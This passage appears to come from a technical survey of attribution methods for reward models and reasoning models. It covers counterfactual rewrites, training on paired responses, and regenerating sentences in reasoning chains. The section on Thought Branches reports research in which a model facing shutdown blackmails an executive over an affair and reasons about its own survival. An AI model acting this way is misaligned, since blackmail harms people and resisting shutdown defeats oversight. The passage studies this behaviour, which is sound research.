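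A researcher who removes an attribute from a passage also needs a control edit, which rewrites the passage but keeps the attribute. Suppose the original scores 3.0 and five such paraphrases score 2.8, 3.2, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. If a version without the attribute scores 2.5, below all five, the attribute probably mattered. If it scores 2.9, it is below the original but within the range of the paraphrases, so rewording alone could explain the drop.

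RATE's second rewrite is a control edit of this kind. Using a single paraphrase as the control keeps polish from building up, because the language model has rewritten both texts once. But a language model told to keep everything may make fewer changes than one told to remove something, and the control would then be too weak.

### Testing explanations in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) uses rewrites to test explanations of individual preferences. A language model reads two responses to the same prompt and suggests behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher, such as giving the solution step by step. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He and colleagues then train the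 first language model to prefer explanations that passed.

The table shows the share of explanations that passed for three reward models. The explainer is a language model with four billion parameters.

| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

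Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but fewer than half of the explanations passed even after training. It is also unclear how many would pass by chance. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass. The figure could be higher because a high score may partly reflect lucky wording, which almost any edit would undo. He and colleagues tried random edits, but they compared how well those edits preserved the rest of the text, not how often they passed.

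Testing both adding and removing a behaviour partly replaces a control edit. If rewriting always raised the score, adding the behaviour would appear to have the expected effect, but removing it would not. The test does not help when each edit makes a different unintended change.

One of their examples has this problem. The prompt was "Why are waves always on land?", and the suggested behaviour was asking the user which type of wave they meant. In the lower-scoring response, the language model replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with this one, and the score rose by 2.47. When it removed a similar request from the higher-scoring response, the score fell by only 0.31. Removing the irrelevant question may account for part of the larger change. Yet two LLM judges gave the method's edits average marks above 9 out of 10 for changing the target behaviour and little else.

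### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers can also train reward models on rewritten responses, which makes such text less unfamiliar to them. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. If $s$ is the score that the training data assigns to response $y$, and $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase, the loss is

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

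where $\alpha$ sets the importance of consistency. Across all the alterations in reWordBench, the average loss of accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Accuracy on the original chat pairs also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. On harder chat questions, paraphrasing still cost 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 before.

This training teaches the model what to ignore. Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also teaches it what to notice. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then writes better or worse versions of an answer that differ in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places pairs of answers after an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. If $\Delta$ is the difference between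 their scores, the loss for such a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest when $\Delta = 0$. The purpose is to remove accidental preferences. If the improved answers also tend to be longer, for example, the reward model could learn to favour length, but this would give it the wrong result on the tied pairs.

Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5% with a nine-billion-parameter base model and the Bradley-Terry loss. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 83.5%. Crome also did better than RRM on reWordBench, although it had not trained on that benchmark's alterations. However, a version of Crome trained to compare two responses directly lost 19.8% of its accuracy between RewardBench and reWordBench, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%.

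He et al. similarly added suspected biases, such as padding, to the worse response in each training pair. One reward model's accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the improvement may have come from extra training.

Unlike the prefixes in PARGS, Crome's rewrites don't simply inherit the original label. But the new labels depend on the language model having made the intended change. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites are approximate and that even a paraphrase can alter the qualities that matter. Better benchmark results show that the pairs are useful for training, but not that every score difference between an answer and its rewrite is correct.

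### Regenerating a sentence in a model's reasoning

A researcher can also let the model that wrote a text continue it differently, instead of asking another model to rewrite it. Two studies do this with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Both studies measure what the model does next, without having an evaluator score the unfinished text.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used ten competition maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning for each problem. To measure the importance of sentence $S_i$, they:

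1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
3. Drop the continuations from the first set that begin with a sentence similar in meaning to $S_i$.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

If $T_i$ is the sentence that the model writes in place of $S_i$, the importance is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

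Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, $A'$ is the final answer without it, and $\not\approx$ means "not similar in meaning to". The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they become more different.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. The two methods can disagree, as they did on a problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated that five digits with four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first bit is a zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it set out to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer of 19. Regeneration showed that the chance of a correct answer rose sharply at this sentence. Forced answers did not show the rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

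### Inserted and regenerated sentences

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared regenerated sentences with sentences from elsewhere. In their main scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that a company executive is about to shut it down and that the executive is having an affair. The researchers collected reasoning that led the model to blackmail the executive, and inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They used four kinds:

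- sentences that the researchers wrote by hand
- sentences from another model's reasoning
- sentences from the same model's reasoning in a different context
- sentences that the model produced at that exact point, which the researchers found by sampling many continuations and keeping those with the intended meaning.

The first three kinds had almost no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. Regenerated sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, gave similar results. The pattern also held when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions instead of the most influential ones.

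The immediate reactions were more alike. The table shows how often the model ignored an inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan in the text that followed. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but did not change its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
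| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Regenerated at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, all four kinds changed the plan about equally often at first, but the first three had almost no final effect. This suggests that the model often changed its plan briefly and later returned to the original. In maths, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than regenerated ones, so the advantage of regeneration depends on the task.

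Regenerated sentences may also work better because they are more specific. After a speculative idea about who might have the executive's passcode, the model wrote, "However, that's speculative." A handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," followed a plain statement of fact that left little to be unsure about. A researcher who wrote a doubt to fit each context might get a larger effect. Macar and colleagues tried an automated agent with access to how likely the model was to write each sentence, but the agent's sentences were still less effective than regenerated ones.

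### Overdetermination

An outcome is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one of them makes no difference. For example, two sentences may state the same fact, and Shapley values handle this by dividing the credit between them. Regeneration adds another kind of overdetermination, because the model may write the missing content again.

Suppose that a language model continues the bread response after its first sentence. It mentions carbon dioxide in 90% of its completions, which score 3.0 on average, and the other 10% average 2.2. The expected finished score is then 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 2.92. If the response with the original sentence scores 3.0, the credit for that sentence depends on the comparison:

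| Comparison | Credit |
|---|---|
| Delete the sentence and leave a gap (score 1.8) | 1.2 |
| Regenerate, keeping only completions without the fact | 0.8 |
| Regenerate, keeping all completions | 0.08 |

The last number is small because the model would almost certainly have mentioned carbon dioxide anyway. It is the right credit for choosing to write that sentence at that point, but the fact may still be important to a reader.

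Bogdan and colleagues discard replacement sentences that are similar to the original, but they check only at the point of the cut, so the idea can still return later. They acknowledge that their method does not fully handle overdetermination. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerate repeatedly until the idea no longer appears, and count the rounds this takes. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," disappeared after about one to four rounds, and the model blackmailed almost as often without them. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

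The result for planning sentences is harder to interpret because the researchers measured it using only continuations in which no similar sentence ever appeared. A model that never writes anything like a plan to threaten the executive has probably not threatened the executive, so part of the large effect may come from selecting these continuations rather than from removing the original sentence.

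### From generators to evaluators

The finding about inserted sentences does not carry over directly to reward models. A reasoning model can ignore a strange sentence and return to its plan in the text it writes next, but a reward model only reads the text and outputs a score, so it cannot recover this way. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that reward models often react to edits that should not matter. LLM judges that reason before grading are closer to the models in these studies, and researchers could regenerate sentences of a judge's reasoning to see which ones affect its verdict.

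Scoring an unfinished response is like forcing the model to answer early, because both can miss the value of a good plan that the model has not yet carried out. Regenerating the response from just before and just after a sentence, as in the test from Chenchen Zhang's survey, avoids this problem because the reward model scores only completed responses.

Regeneration also replaces everything after the cut, so the credit given to the removed sentence includes its influence on later text, such as an explanation it prompted. Filling only the gap keeps the later text fixed, but the language model can then use that text to guess what was missing.

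### The number of completions needed

Estimating an expected finished score takes many completions because their scores vary. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ completions has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To estimate the expected score to within a margin of $m$ with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

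| Margin of error | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 4 | 16 | 62 |
| ±0.2 | 25 | 97 | 385 |
| ±0.1 | 97 | 385 | 1,537 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many completions. Credit is the difference between two expected scores, so estimating it with the same margin takes twice as many completions for each score as the table lists. If the model is right about half the time, 100 continuations on each side, as in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment, give a margin of about 14 percentage points on the difference in accuracy. Filtering leaves fewer completions, which makes the estimate even less precise. In the bread example, only about 10 of 100 completions would lack the fact.

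Their chains of reasoning averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If a researcher generates 100 continuations at every sentence, and each is about as long as the text it replaces, analyzing a single chain takes roughly 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues say the amount of computation is the main limitation of their approach and suggest concentrating on the positions that matter most.

The compute required also explains the appeal of SCAR's blanks, which need only seven runs of the reward model for the bread response. With real completions instead of blanks, estimating the value of every incomplete subset to within 0.1 would take 7 × 385 = 2,695 completions, if $\sigma$ is 1. But the empty response would then have a meaningful value, the average score of the language model's responses to that prompt, and the credits would add up to the response's score minus that average.

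A sentence's credit depends on which model writes the replacements, and sampling more completions doesn't change that. Switching models can change the credit's sign. Suppose the bread response scores 3.0, and versions with a regenerated middle sentence average 2.0 when a weak model writes it and 3.1 when a strong model does. The original sentence gets a credit of 1.0 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. Both credits are correct, because the sentence is better than what the weak model would have written and slightly worse than what the strong model would have.

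When the credits are used for training, the model being trained is the natural choice to write the replacements, since its replacements are what it would otherwise have written. As the model improves, its replacements improve too, so a sentence that received positive credit early in training may receive none later. When the credits are used to explain a response to a reader, no model is the obvious choice, and a credit means little unless the researcher says which model wrote the replacement.
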